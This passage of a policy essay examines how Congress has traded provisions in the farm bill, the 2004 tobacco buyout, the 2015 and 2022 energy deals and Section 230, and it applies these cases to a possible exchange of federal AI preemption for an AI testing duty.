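A drawback of the deal, as Ferejohn pointed out, is that it helps the poor by also subsidizing fairly well-off producers. According to Coppess, the median household running a commercial farm had an income of nearly $180,000 in 2022, while a family of four qualified for food stamps only with an income below about $40,500. But most of the money goes to food aid, which city members wanted. Coppess cites a 2024 projection of $1.15 trillion over ten years for food stamps, now called the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), and $285 billion for crop programs, crop insurance and conservation combined. That is about $4 of food aid for each $1 of farm support, though Congress would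 presumably have provided some of the food aid without a trade.

The arrangement has protected food stamps much better inside the farm bill than outside it. In 1981 President Reagan got Congress to cut food stamps through reconciliation. The program soon began growing again, while several job and education programs without such allies shrank or disappeared. In 1995 Republicans from farm districts stopped Speaker Newt Gingrich from handing the program over to the states. But the next year's welfare law, also a reconciliation bill, removed most legal immigrants from food stamps and lowered the maximum benefits. Enrollment soon fell to 17.8 million, about 10 million below its 1994 level, although a strong economy probably accounted for part of the drop. Threatening to vote against crop subsidies gave city members little influence over either reconciliation law.

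### The defeat and split of 2013

By 2010 the rural share of the population had fallen to about 19 percent, so members of Congress from farm areas should have needed city votes more than ever. But the parties had also sorted by geography, leaving fewer rural Democrats who wanted crop subsidies and would accept some cuts to food aid, and fewer northeastern Republicans who would resist deep cuts. Those members had made it easier to find terms both sides could accept.

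In 2013 the House Agriculture Committee approved a farm bill that cut SNAP by more than $20 billion over ten years. Just before the final vote, Majority Leader Eric Cantor backed an amendment to let states impose work requirements on SNAP recipients and keep some of the money they saved. The House adopted the amendment and then defeated the bill, 195 to 234. Only 24 Democrats voted for it, and 62 Republicans voted against it.

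Collin Peterson of Minnesota, the committee's senior Democrat, said that at least 50 Democrats had been ready to vote yes before the amendment. If he was right, the bill would have gained 26 yes votes without the amendment and passed 221 to 208. It could still have passed if dropping the amendment had lost a few Republican votes. Sheingate (2013), in *The Future of Farm Bills*, saw the defeat as a sign of how hard legislating had become in a polarized Congress.

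House Republicans then split farm programs and food aid into separate bills and passed both without a Democratic vote. In July they passed a farm bill without SNAP, 216 to 208, over the objections of more than 500 groups, including the American Farm Bureau Federation. In September they passed a food aid bill that cut nearly $40 billion, 217 to 210.

Conservatives who disliked both farm subsidies and food stamps (SNAP) had hoped that separating them would make each easier to cut. But the Democratic majority in the Senate wouldn't accept the House's SNAP cuts, and negotiators recombined the programs in one bill. The law that Congress passed in 2014 cut SNAP by $8 billion, less than half of what the House committee had first proposed, and reduced the work requirement to a set of pilot projects.

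Much the same happened in 2018. The House defeated the farm bill 198 to 213, partly because some conservatives withheld their votes to force a vote on immigration. A month later it passed the bill 213 to 211 without any Democratic votes, and the two chambers agreed on a compromise after the midterm elections.

### The 2025 budget law and the new farm bill

In 2025 Republicans increased farm funding without a deal over food stamps by using a reconciliation bill, which needed no Democratic votes. The resulting budget law, from which the Senate had removed the AI moratorium, cut SNAP by nearly $190 billion over ten years and added more than $60 billion for farm programs. It also extended the main crop subsidies through 2031, which left farm-state members with much less reason to make concessions for a new farm bill.

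But they still wanted some things that reconciliation couldn't easily provide. Corn growers, for example, wanted stations to be able to sell gasoline with 15 percent ethanol all year. A farm bill would also need Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats wanted to delay the part of the 2025 law that makes a state pay some of the cost of SNAP benefits if its payment error rate is above 6 percent.

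John Boozman, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Agriculture Committee, offered to delay the charge by one year and called this his "best and final offer" (Koons, *Why the Farm Bill proposal failed in US Senate Ag committee*, 2026). Democrats insisted on two years. On August 6, 2026, the committee rejected his bill (Roll Call, *Farm bill rejected in partisan split over food stamp cost-sharing*, 2026) by a vote of 10 to 11 (Wallace, *Senate farm bill stalls after deadlock over SNAP funding*, 2026). Two Republicans were absent. Had they been there, Boozman would probably have won in committee, but he would still have needed Democratic votes on the floor.

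On December 6 the leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees released an agreed text with a two-year delay and year-round sales of the ethanol blend, according to MPR News' *U.S. farm bill text released, calls for food-aid program renewal* (2026). Democrats had won both chambers by then, so Boozman could expect worse terms if he waited until January. Supporters hoped for a vote before the end of the year.

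If the bill passes, it will show that the old trade still works, though on worse terms for city members. The ethanol change would be permanent, while Democrats would get only two years' relief from one part of a law that made much larger cuts.

### Tobacco growers and the FDA

Since the Depression, the government had supported tobacco prices and used quotas to limit how much growers could sell. The quotas became valuable property that owners could sell or rent out. As cigarette makers bought more foreign leaf, the government kept cutting the quotas, and quota owners wanted Congress to buy them out before they lost more.

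Health groups wanted Congress to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco. The agency had tried to do so in the 1990s, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given it the authority.

Matthew Myers, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, thought that neither measure could pass alone, according to California Healthline's *Senate Passes Legislation To Allow FDA To Regulate Tobacco Products*. He had some evidence from the House, which put a taxpayer-funded buyout into a large corporate tax bill in June 2004 but on July 13 passed an amendment to a spending bill barring the use of taxpayers' money to administer a buyout. Myers (2004), in *House Votes Against Taxpayer-Funded Tobacco Buyout*, concluded that the House's buyout could survive only as part of a bigger bill. However, the House passed the amendment by voice vote, so nobody knows how many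 members opposed the buyout.

The tax bill was a good one to attach the deal to because it ended an export subsidy that had led to European tariffs on American goods. On July 15 the Senate voted 78 to 15 to add an amendment by Mike DeWine, an Ohio Republican, and Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat. The amendment combined their FDA bill with a buyout that Mitch McConnell of Kentucky had written and tobacco companies would pay for, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Public Health Groups Applaud Historic Senate Vote to Regulate Tobacco Products*. It would have let the FDA require larger warnings and much less nicotine, but not ban cigarettes or remove nicotine completely, CBS News reported.

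Some senators disliked the program, including Don Nickles of Oklahoma, the Republican chair of the Budget Committee, who called it a "waste of money," according to The Washington Times (2004). Others may have voted yes mainly to get the tax bill moving. Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Finance Committee, said in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA amendment* (2004) that considering the amendment made it possible to start negotiating with the House on a "must-pass" bill. So some of the 78 senators who voted yes probably would not have fought for tobacco regulation.

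### What the conference did

| Version | Money for growers | Who would pay | FDA authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, June 2004 | $9.6 billion | Taxpayers | No |
| Senate, July 2004 | $12 billion | Tobacco companies | Yes |
| Final law, October 2004 | About $10 billion | Tobacco companies | No |

When the conference met in October, supporters of regulation proposed adding $2 billion to the buyout and paying it over seven years instead of ten if the bill also gave the FDA authority over tobacco. Four tobacco-state members voted against this twice in two days, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco-State Lawmakers Vote Against $2 Billion More for Growers* (2004). They were Jim Bunning of Kentucky, Richard Burr of North Carolina, Bob Goodlatte of Virginia and McConnell, whose buyout plan had been half of the Senate's trade.

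The members who refused the extra money for their growers could already expect about $10 billion without FDA regulation, so the health groups were offering only $2 billion more for accepting it. If the buyout had depended on the FDA provision, they would have had to choose between $12 billion and nothing. Their states also had cigarette factories, and although Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, supported FDA regulation, most of its competitors opposed it.

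CancerNetwork's *Congress Denies FDA Power to Regulate Tobacco Products* reported that the conference dropped the FDA provision and kept the buyout, which ended the quota system. The House approved the conference version 280 to 141 on October 7.

Supporters of regulation dropped their threat to filibuster in the Senate after leaders promised a voice vote on a separate FDA bill, according to California Healthline's *Senate Approves Corporate Tax Bill Without FDA Tobacco Regulation Provision*. The Tan Sheet's *FDA tobacco regulation burns out* (2004) reported that the Senate passed the separate bill by unanimous consent on October 10 and sent it to the House. The Senate passed the tax bill the next day. The House never took up the FDA bill, which died when that Congress ended.

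DeWine and Kennedy had therefore traded their last leverage for a promise that the Senate could keep without changing the law. Senators who opposed regulation had little reason to object to the separate bill, since they could expect the House to ignore it.

### Why food stamps survived and tobacco regulation didn't

Farm members needed city votes every few years, so if they had broken the deal on food stamps in 1973, they would have faced the same city members at the next renewal. Tobacco growers needed Congress only once. The 2004 law promised them ten years of payments and abolished the quotas, so they had little to fear from angry health groups afterward.

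The two trades also went through different conferences. Members of the agriculture committees usually negotiated the farm bill, and they knew that a bill without food stamps could fail on the floor. The 2004 conference was about corporate taxes, and its bill had plenty of votes without the FDA provision. A majority of each chamber's negotiators must approve a conference agreement, so the House negotiators could keep the FDA provision out by themselves. The Senate negotiators could in theory have blocked the buyout in return, but they included McConnell and Bunning, and most of the others wanted the tax bill.

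The health groups' biggest problem was that both chambers had passed a buyout and only the Senate had passed regulation. Negotiators could easily treat the buyout as settled and argue about the rest. Supporters of an AI testing duty would run the same risk if both chambers passed the subsidy or preemption being traded for the duty and only one passed the duty itself.

Putting both halves of each trade in one bill wasn't enough to protect it, because crop subsidies can work without food stamps and a tobacco buyout can work without FDA regulation. In 2013 the House separated farm programs from food aid, but the Senate didn't agree to the split. The farm trade held while its two sides needed each other's votes, and reconciliation reduced that need in 2025.

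### Whether the buyout delayed or helped the 2009 law

Congress finally passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009, by 79 to 17 in the Senate and 307 to 97 in the House. President Obama signed it on June 22. The law lets the FDA set standards for what is in tobacco products, require companies to disclose ingredients and research, and ban flavorings other than menthol, according to *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products*. It also bans descriptions such as "light" and "mild." As in the 2004 version, the FDA cannot eliminate nicotine completely.

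The buyout arguably hurt regulation. Health groups had one thing the growers badly wanted, help in passing a buyout, and after 2004 the growers no longer needed it. Paying the growers also failed to win over the tobacco states. McConnell voted no in 2009, and Burr, by then a senator, led the opposition. The law came nearly five years after the buyout, and an effective law passed with the buyout would have had that time to reduce smoking.

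But the buyout also ended a financial interest that growers shared with cigarette companies. A grower who owned a quota lost money whenever falling sales led the government to shrink it. After 2004 quotas no longer existed, and many growers quit. The number of farms growing tobacco fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to about 16,000 in 2007, so members of Congress from tobacco states had far fewer growers to answer to.

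Growers were not a major obstacle in 2004, which weakens this argument. Many of them were already working with the health groups, and the members who voted against the extra $2 billion were turning down money for growers. The buyout may have removed an ally of the health groups more than an opponent.

The Senate votes give a rough test of whether the buyout was needed. The FDA provision got 78 votes in 2004 with a buyout attached and 79 in 2009 without one, so the buyout was clearly not essential by then. But the Democratic caucus had about ten more senators in 2009, and Democrats were more likely to support regulation. The growers' money may well have won several Republican votes in 2004, which Democrats later replaced by winning elections. Elections also affected the rest of the process. The House passed an FDA bill by 326 to 102 in 2008, but the Bush administration threatened a veto and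 the Senate didn't act. The bill became law within months of Obama taking office.

There is less evidence that the buyout weakened the eventual law, since the main limits on the FDA were already in the 2004 version. In *Compromise or Capitulation?*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) criticized the 2009 law as too generous to the industry. They warned that companies could use FDA regulation to improve their image, and they objected to giving tobacco interests seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. They also thought earlier compromises with the industry had sacrificed long-term progress for short-term gains. But these criticisms are about dealing with cigarette companies, which still had plenty of influence in 2009, and buying out the growers had done little to reduce that influence.

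## Energy deals of 2015 and 2022: exchange in one law and exchange by promise

Supporters of tobacco regulation gave up their last leverage in 2004 for a separate vote on their own bill. Senator Joe Manchin took a similar risk in 2022, when he helped pass a climate law after Democratic leaders promised him later action on energy permits. Congressional leaders had avoided that risk in December 2015 by putting both halves of an energy trade into one funding law, which ended the ban on crude oil exports and extended tax credits for wind and solar power.

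### What each party wanted in 2015

Congress banned most crude oil exports in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo. The ban mattered little while American production was falling. Then the shale boom raised production from 5.4 million barrels a day in 2009 to 9.4 million in 2015, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Crude Oil Markets* (2020). Many American refineries worked best with heavier oil, and pipeline companies couldn't add capacity fast enough, so producers had to sell at a discount. At one point in 2011, American oil was about $31 a barrel cheaper than foreign oil.

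Republicans controlled both chambers but couldn't end the oil export ban by themselves. The House passed a repeal in October 2015 by 261 to 159, short of the 290 votes needed to override President Obama's threatened veto. Gardner (2015) reported in *House passes bill axing oil export ban, veto looms* that only 26 Democrats voted yes, even though Republicans had added money for American cargo ships to attract them. Supporters of repeal in the Senate also lacked enough Democratic votes.

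Democrats had a poor fallback too. The tax credit for wind power had expired at the end of 2014, and the credit for large solar projects was due to fall from 30 percent of their cost to 10 percent after 2016.

Reuters (2015) reported that Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, told Harry Reid of Nevada, his Democratic counterpart, that he wanted to end the export ban more than anything else in the budget talks. Few of Reid's colleagues agreed with McConnell about exports, but Reid saw a chance to get "things I've never been able to accomplish." Reid also sympathized with the drillers, and two Democratic senators, Heidi Heitkamp of North Dakota and Manchin, badly wanted to end the ban. Gasoline was cheap that year, so Democrats had less reason to fear that voters would blame them for higher prices.

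Many Democrats wanted the renewable credits to be permanent, or at least to last ten years. The oil magnates Charles and David Koch lobbied Republicans to reject them entirely. Democrats and Republicans settled on five years, with both credits shrinking toward the end.

| Year | Wind credit, share of full value | Large solar projects, credit as share of cost | Solar credit without the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
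| 2015–2016 | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 2017 | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| 2018 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2019 | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| 2020 | 0 | 26% | 10% |
| 2021 | 0 | 22% | 10% |
| Later | 0 | 10% | 10% |

The full wind credit was 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour for a plant's first ten years. A 100-megawatt wind farm running at 37 percent of capacity would earn about $7.5 million a year from it. Democrats also won a change that let solar developers qualify by starting construction by the deadline rather than finishing it.

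### How leaders assembled the votes

Independent refiners expected oil exports to raise the price they paid for American crude, so leaders offered them a larger tax deduction for transporting it. The benefit was modest, at most 1.575 percent of those transport costs, or about $1.6 million on $100 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Crude Oil Exports and Related Provisions in P.L. 114-113*.

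American shipowners wanted a law requiring exporters to use their ships. Instead, they got a higher subsidy for ships in a program that keeps vessels available for wartime. It rose from $3.1 million to about $5 million a year per ship. But only two of the 57 ships in the program at the end of 2015 were tankers, and the shipowners who later lost business mostly ran tankers between American ports. GAO found that their crude shipments from the Gulf Coast to the East Coast fell by 57 percent in 2016. The deal therefore left many of the companies it hurt without compensation.

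E&E News reported that leaders split the renewable credits between two bills. The tax bill, which House Republicans liked, extended the wind credit for only two years. Leaders put the remaining years, the solar credit and the oil provision into the spending bill, which they expected to pass mostly with Democratic votes. Conservatives could then vote for the tax cuts without voting for the whole renewable deal.

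The House passed the spending bill by 316 to 113, with 166 Democrats in favor. The Senate passed the combined tax and spending measure by 65 to 33 on December 18, and Obama signed it that day. Both counts are from Insurance Journal's *U.S. Spending Bill to End Oil Export Ban* (2015). Many of those Democrats still disliked oil exports, but they were also voting on the credits and a year of government funding, and neither party had to trust the other to hold a later vote.

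The terms were still uneven because Republicans got a permanent repeal, while Democrats got credits with an end date. Oil Change International's *Dirty deal lubricates the path to oil exports* (2015) complained about this and cited government modeling in which a shrinking five-year wind credit had hardly more effect than no credit.

### What the credits and the exports did

Three months later, the same government laboratory published a much higher estimate for the credits that Congress had actually passed. In *Impacts of Federal Tax Credit Extensions on Renewable Deployment*, Mai, Cole and colleagues (2016) used one model from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory to find the cheapest mix of large power plants that could meet demand, and another to predict how many customers would install rooftop solar. They ran the models with and without the extended credits, under two forecasts of natural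 gas prices.

With gas prices at the level the government expected, the increase in renewable capacity from the credits peaked at 53 gigawatts in 2022. By 2030 capacity was almost the same with or without the credits, so they mainly led developers to build sooner. The credits prevented 540 million metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions from 2016 to 2030, nearly all of them before 2022.

With cheap gas, the credits added at most 48 gigawatts, but they avoided 1,420 million tons because the new plants displaced more coal and the effect lasted through 2030. Renewables then supplied 25 percent of electricity with the credits and 22 percent without them.

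Both estimates assumed that the Clean Power Plan, Obama's limit on power plant emissions, would take effect. It never did, because the Supreme Court blocked it in February 2016. With such a limit in place, extra wind farms partly free other plants to emit more, so the credits may have avoided more emissions than the models predicted. The researchers also left out any cost reductions from building more wind and solar plants, but they ignored local opposition and construction delays too, which would have reduced the credits' effect.

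GAO studied the oil half of the deal by comparing the prices producers in each state received with the international price from January 2009 to March 2020, looking for sudden shifts. In four of the five largest oil states, prices rose by 4 to 9 percent relative to the international price in the months after the repeal. Exports grew from 465,000 barrels a day in 2015 to almost 3 million in 2019, and production rose by about a third, to 12.8 million barrels a day.

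Eight of the nine economists and market analysts GAO interviewed thought higher prices and new buyers had encouraged production. But shale output had been growing for years, and new pipelines also raised prices, so the repeal can't explain the whole increase. Refiners' margins probably shrank. The gap between gasoline and crude prices fell by 9 to 17 percent in those four states in 2016, and refiners couldn't pass higher crude prices on to drivers because gasoline prices depend on the world market.

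### Whether the 2015 trade reduced emissions

GAO didn't estimate emissions. Before the repeal, several people had tried to estimate them, starting from government forecasts of how much more oil American companies would pump.

Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, explained his method in CFR's *Oil Exports Budget Deal?* (2015). The government's modelers expected no extra production if American oil resources were about as large as they thought, and 220,000 extra barrels a day if resources were much larger. Levi gave each case even odds. He then allowed for the world market, where extra American oil lowers the price slightly, so that other producers pump less and consumers burn more. If a 1 percent change in price changes supply by 0.5 percent and demand by 0.2 percent, the share of the extra oil that adds to world consumption is

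0.2 / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.29

Levi's central estimate was about 7 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. In *Budget Deal Oil-for-Renewables Trade Would Substantially Reduce Carbon Emissions*, Sivaram and Levi compared a similar estimate with industry forecasts for wind and solar, and concluded that the whole trade would avoid about 35 million tons a year through 2020. Others expected exports to add more emissions. Inside Climate News' *U.S. Oil Exports Would Worsen Global Warming, Government Auditors Say* cites estimates by NERA Economic Consulting and Resources for the Future, a research institute. In 2020 Greenpeace, which wanted Congress to restore the ban, published a far higher figure.

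| Half of the trade | Estimate by | Change in emissions, million metric tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Oil exports | CFR | +7 |
| Oil exports | NERA | +12 |
| Oil exports | Resources for the Future | +22 |
| Oil exports | Greenpeace | Up to +73 to +165 |
| Credits, 2016–2020 | Sivaram and Levi | −40 |
| Credits, average for 2016–2030 | Mai and colleagues | −36 to −95 |

The early forecasts badly underestimated exports, but exports are a poor guide to emissions. Sending France a barrel that an American refinery would otherwise have used does not increase world consumption. The effect on emissions depends mainly on how much the repeal increased oil production, which nobody has measured.

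GAO's price data allow a rough estimate of the added emissions. If producers' prices rose by 4 to 9 percent and supply responded as Levi assumed, production would have been 2 to 4.5 percent higher, or about 190,000 to 420,000 barrels a day. At half a ton of carbon dioxide per barrel, and with 29 percent of the extra oil adding to world consumption, emissions would have risen by about 10 to 22 million tons a year, less than the credits would have prevented.

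But shale drillers may respond to prices more strongly than Levi assumed. The ban would also have held production back more each year as output grew, because refineries could process only a limited amount of light oil. If the repeal added about 700,000 barrels a day, or a fifth of the growth from 2015 to 2019, it would have canceled the credits' effect under the lower estimate.

Storrow (2017), in *This oil law was sold as climate friendly. It might not be*, raised the further problem that American refineries kept processing heavy foreign crude and exported more petroleum coke, a dirty byproduct that power plants abroad burn with coal. The 2015 deal probably reduced emissions in its first few years, when the credits had their largest effect. It is unclear whether the deal will have reduced them by 2030, and the exports can continue long after the last plants built under the 2015 credits stop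 earning them.

### Manchin's vote and the promise about permits

In 2022 Democrats needed Manchin's vote for the Inflation Reduction Act, the budget bill he and Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced hours after the Senate passed the chip subsidies. Schumer, Speaker Nancy Pelosi and President Biden promised him that Congress would pass a separate permitting bill by the end of September. The permitting bill would set deadlines for environmental reviews, limit lawsuits, help developers build power lines between states, and clear the way for the Mountain Valley Pipeline, a 303-mile natural gas line from West Virginia to Virginia that opponents had repeatedly stopped in court.

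Leaders couldn't copy the 2015 deal. They were passing the climate law through reconciliation because no Republican would vote for it, and review deadlines and limits on lawsuits would almost certainly have failed the Byrd rule.

Manchin did get some protection for fossil fuels into the climate law itself. For ten years, the government may not lease offshore areas for wind power unless it offered at least 60 million offshore acres for oil and gas in the previous year. An administration that wants wind farms therefore has a reason to keep holding oil sales. Manchin had no comparable way to enforce the permitting promise.

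The Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act on August 7 by 51 to 50, and Biden signed it on August 16. Manchin could still oppose Democrats on other votes, but they already had the vote they had wanted most from him.

### Why the leaders couldn't deliver

As he had promised, Schumer used his control of the Senate's schedule to put Manchin's permitting text into the must-pass stopgap funding bill that September. But ending debate took 60 votes and Democrats had 50, so even with every Democrat he needed ten Republicans, and he had no way to make them vote yes.

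Many Republicans wanted faster permits, but they were angry about the climate law, and McConnell urged them to vote no. Republicans had received nothing for Manchin's vote in August, so they saw no reason in September to help deliver what he had been promised for it. Some preferred a stronger permitting bill by Shelley Moore Capito, the other senator from West Virginia.

Democrats were divided as well. More than 70 House Democrats asked their leaders to keep the permitting text out of the funding bill, and Bernie Sanders opposed it in the Senate. They had promised Manchin nothing, and once the climate law was in force, they could oppose his bill without putting that law at risk. On September 27, shortly before a vote he was going to lose, Manchin asked Schumer to remove the permitting text. The Senate then voted 72 to 23 to move ahead with the funding bill.

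In December, negotiators left a revised version out of the annual defense bill. Schumer gave Manchin a vote on adding it as an amendment, and Biden endorsed it. On December 15 the Senate split 47 to 47, 13 votes short of the 60 needed. Most Republicans and several members of the Democratic caucus voted no. The House had already passed the defense bill, so adopting the amendment would have required another House vote.

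Manchin might have done better by insisting on the permitting vote first, since Democrats could have passed the climate law through reconciliation until September 30. But Republicans would have known that passing his permitting bill would help the climate law pass, and could have blocked both. He may have been right to take the offer, because he supported much of the climate law anyway, so even a fairly doubtful promise was worth having. If he made a mistake, it was assuming that the agreement of three leaders also covered the members whose votes they needed.

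### What the debt-limit law delivered

After winning the House in the 2022 elections, Republicans refused in spring 2023 to raise the government's borrowing limit without concessions. They wanted limits on environmental reviews for their own reasons, and the White House still owed Manchin a permitting law. The resulting Fiscal Responsibility Act passed the House by 314 to 117 and the Senate by 63 to 36, and Biden signed it on June 3.

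| In the September 2022 bill | In the 2023 debt-limit law |
|---|---|
| Deadlines for environmental reviews | Yes, generally two years for large projects and one year for smaller ones |
| Approval of the Mountain Valley Pipeline | Yes |
| Less time for opponents to sue over permits | No |
| Stronger federal power to approve lines between states | No, only a study of how much power regions can exchange |

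Manchin did best on the pipeline. The law approved its existing permits, gave the Army Corps of Engineers 21 days to issue the rest, and barred courts from reviewing them. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, tried to remove the provision and lost 30 to 69. A federal appeals court halted construction anyway in July, but the Supreme Court let it resume within weeks, and the pipeline began carrying gas in June 2024.

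This is weak evidence that side promises work. Democrats failed twice to deliver when they depended on Republican goodwill, and succeeded when Republicans needed a deal of their own. The two sides also kept the parts that Republicans liked best, while supporters of renewable energy, who wanted more power lines, got a study instead.

Manchin tried again in 2024 with John Barrasso, a Wyoming Republican. Their bill cleared the energy committee but never got a full Senate vote, and Manchin retired in January 2025. In September 2026 senators announced a permitting bill that combined parts of the Manchin-Barrasso bill with new sections, according to Johnson (2026), in *Senators Revive Permit Reform 'Dirty Deal' with Trump White House*. Congress passed the new bill after the midterms, as Blum reported, more than four years after leaders had promised Manchin a permitting law.

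Democrats now worried that the Trump administration would block wind and solar projects. Daly (2026) reported in *Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill to speed approvals* that when senators announced the bill, Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island was still asking how it would prevent this. A faster review does little for a developer if officials have already decided to refuse the permit.

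### The 2025 rollback

The Inflation Reduction Act restored the wind and solar credits to full value and offered them to new projects into the 2030s. In July 2025 Republicans withdrew most of that offer in the same budget law that cut food stamps. A wind or solar project that began construction after July 4, 2026 can claim the credits only if it is running by the end of 2027. The credit of up to $7,500 for a new electric car ended in September 2025, and the credit for home solar panels ended that December. Nuclear, geothermal and battery projects kept their credits for longer.

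Democrats had hoped that factories and solar farms in Republican districts would protect the credits. Twenty-one House Republicans asked their leaders in March 2025 to preserve the credits, but nearly all of them voted for the final bill, which also contained the tax cuts they wanted. Senators who defended the credits won only a softer deadline for projects that started construction within a year.

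Developers keep the credits on plants they have already built, and the five-year extension from 2015 had already run in full before the rollback. But the rollback shows why tax credits are vulnerable even when Congress passes both halves of a trade together. They affect the budget, so a later Congress can end them by simple majority through reconciliation, while a bill to restore the oil export ban would probably need 60 votes in the Senate. A duty to test AI systems would have similar protection against repeal, but the money to enforce it would not.

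An exception in the 2015 law lets presidents restrict crude exports for up to a year at a time in an emergency, but none has used it. In the fall of 2026, the war with Iran pushed diesel to a record $6.52 a gallon, and some Republicans called for a ban on diesel exports. The 2015 law would not have prevented one, because it covers only crude oil. Trump still ruled out a diesel ban a month before the midterms, according to Fortune's *After threatening to ban U.S. exports of diesel fuel, Trump admits* (2026). Analysts had warned that a ban could eventually backfire by reducing gasoline supplies, and the United States had just agreed with its main allies not to limit energy exports to one another.

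## Federal rules traded for limits on states and lawsuits: the internet in 1996 and chemicals in 2016

When Congress puts both parts of a trade in one law, as it did with oil exports and renewable energy credits in 2015, neither side has to vote first, but there is no guarantee that both parts will last. In 1996 Congress passed criminal limits on indecent material online together with legal immunity for online services. The Supreme Court struck down most of the limits about 16 months later, while the immunity remained in force. In 2016 chemical companies accepted stronger federal review of their products in return for preemption of some state rules, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has since fallen years behind on the reviews.

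The 1996 internet law and the 2016 chemicals law are closer precedents for AI preemption than the farm and energy deals, because in both cases an industry wanted relief from state law or lawsuits and the public was supposed to get federal protection.

### Two rival bills about children online

In February 1995 Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, introduced the Communications Decency Act. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the bill would make it a crime to knowingly send or show obscene or indecent material to minors online. The First Amendment doesn't protect obscene material, but "indecent" material includes a lot that adults may lawfully see. In June the Senate voted 84 to 16 to add Exon's text to a large bill on telephone and cable competition.

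Chris Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, both then in the House, wanted to leave the job to parents and online companies. A New York judge had just made that risky for the companies. In May 1995, the judge ruled that Prodigy, an online service, was a publisher, legally responsible for what its users wrote, because it screened its message boards for offensive posts. CompuServe, which didn't screen, had won a similar case in 1991, so a company could reduce its legal risk by not screening posts.

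Cox and Wyden proposed that the law not treat an online service as the publisher of what other people post, and that a service be free to remove offensive material in good faith. In *Section 230*, Cox describes this as a separate bill written to oppose Exon's. In August, the House voted 420 to 4 to add it to its own telecommunications bill.

Negotiators from the two chambers then kept both the immunity and the crimes Exon had proposed, and put them in the same title of the final bill. Their report, which Goldman reprints in *47 USC 230's Legislative History*, shows that only the House bill had included the immunity. On February 1, 1996, the House passed the Telecommunications Act by 414 to 16 and the Senate by 91 to 5. President Clinton signed it a week later.

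In Techdirt's *Author Of Section 230 Chris Cox Says All The Critics Are Wrong* (2020), Cox rejects the common account of the immunity, now called Section 230, as the industry's half of a bargain. The votes support him. Each measure had passed its own chamber easily, so neither needed the other's supporters. But by February both measures were in one package, and a member who disliked the immunity could still tell parents that the same law punished people who sent pornography to children. Kosseff (2023), in *What Was the Purpose of Section 230?*, finds that the immunity had several purposes, which shifted as the text moved through Congress.

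### How the courts removed one half and widened the other

The American Civil Liberties Union sued on the day Clinton signed the law. A second group of plaintiffs, led by the American Library Association, included America Online (AOL), CompuServe, Prodigy and Microsoft.

The Supreme Court held in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (June 1997) that the limits were too vague and suppressed too much speech between adults. Websites could in theory have avoided prosecution by checking users' ages, but most noncommercial sites couldn't afford to.

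The government asked the Court to save as much of the law as possible. Exon's provisions amended the Communications Act of 1934, which has a severability clause. According to the government's brief, posted by the University of Oregon, the clause provides that if a court strikes down one provision, "the remainder of the chapter" stands. The justices accepted this argument for one section, where they cut the words "or indecent" and kept the ban on obscene material, according to FindLaw's summary. Section 230 is part of the same chapter, so the clause would have protected it too, though none of the plaintiffs had challenged it.

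Five months later, a federal appeals court greatly strengthened the immunity in *Zeran v. AOL*. Soon after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts with jokes about the attack and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts, and at one point he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to AOL, but new posts kept appearing, so he sued the company for acting too slowly.

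Under traditional law, a bookstore isn't responsible for a libel in a book unless it knows or should know about it. Zeran argued that Section 230 stopped courts from treating AOL as a publisher but left it with a bookstore's duty to act once he had complained. The court disagreed because it considered a distributor one kind of publisher, and it warned that if complaints created liability, companies would delete whatever anyone complained about. Other courts followed this reading, though Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2020 that the reading went beyond the text of the law.

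AOL helped overturn the criminal limits in June and used the immunity to win its own case in November. Supporters of the limits had to start again, now without the immunity to offer in exchange. Congress passed a narrower law on material harmful to minors in 1998, but courts kept it from ever taking effect.

### Making one half depend on the other

Congress could have included a non-severability clause, which would have ended the immunity if a court struck down the indecency limits. Such a clause changes who has a reason to sue.

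Suppose preemption of state laws is worth 4 to an AI developer and a federal testing duty is worth -1, so a law containing both is worth 3. If the two provisions are severable, a developer that gets a court to strike down the duty keeps preemption and has 4. With a non-severability clause, the same ruling would also end preemption and leave the developer with 0. It would do better not to challenge the duty, and might even help the government defend it.

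The clause wouldn't deter everyone. A company that does business only in states without AI laws gets little from preemption, so it might challenge the duty anyway. An opponent of preemption could also challenge the duty in the hope of getting both struck down. Congress could reduce the damage by writing a backup into the law. In 1985 it gave the Comptroller General a power over automatic spending cuts and added another procedure in case the courts struck that power down. The Supreme Court did so in 1986, and the backup took effect. An AI law could likewise provide that if a court strikes down a testing duty, a simpler duty to report incidents replaces it.

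A federal testing requirement would probably be more likely to survive a court challenge than Exon's limits, which punished speech directly. Requirements to publish safety plans are more vulnerable to a challenge, because the First Amendment also restricts the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated certain kinds of content.

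Preemption of state AI laws most resembles Section 230 in its timing. Judges could apply Section 230's immunity as soon as it became law, without waiting for an agency, and they could do the same with preemption. A testing duty usually needs an agency to write rules first. The two differ in that Section 230 protects companies from most lawsuits over users' posts, whereas a law that overrides state AI statutes could still let injured people sue.

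A non-severability clause also does not help when a federal duty survives in court but an agency neglects it. The 2016 chemicals law partly addresses this problem by making preemption depend on what the agency does.

### The bargain over chemicals

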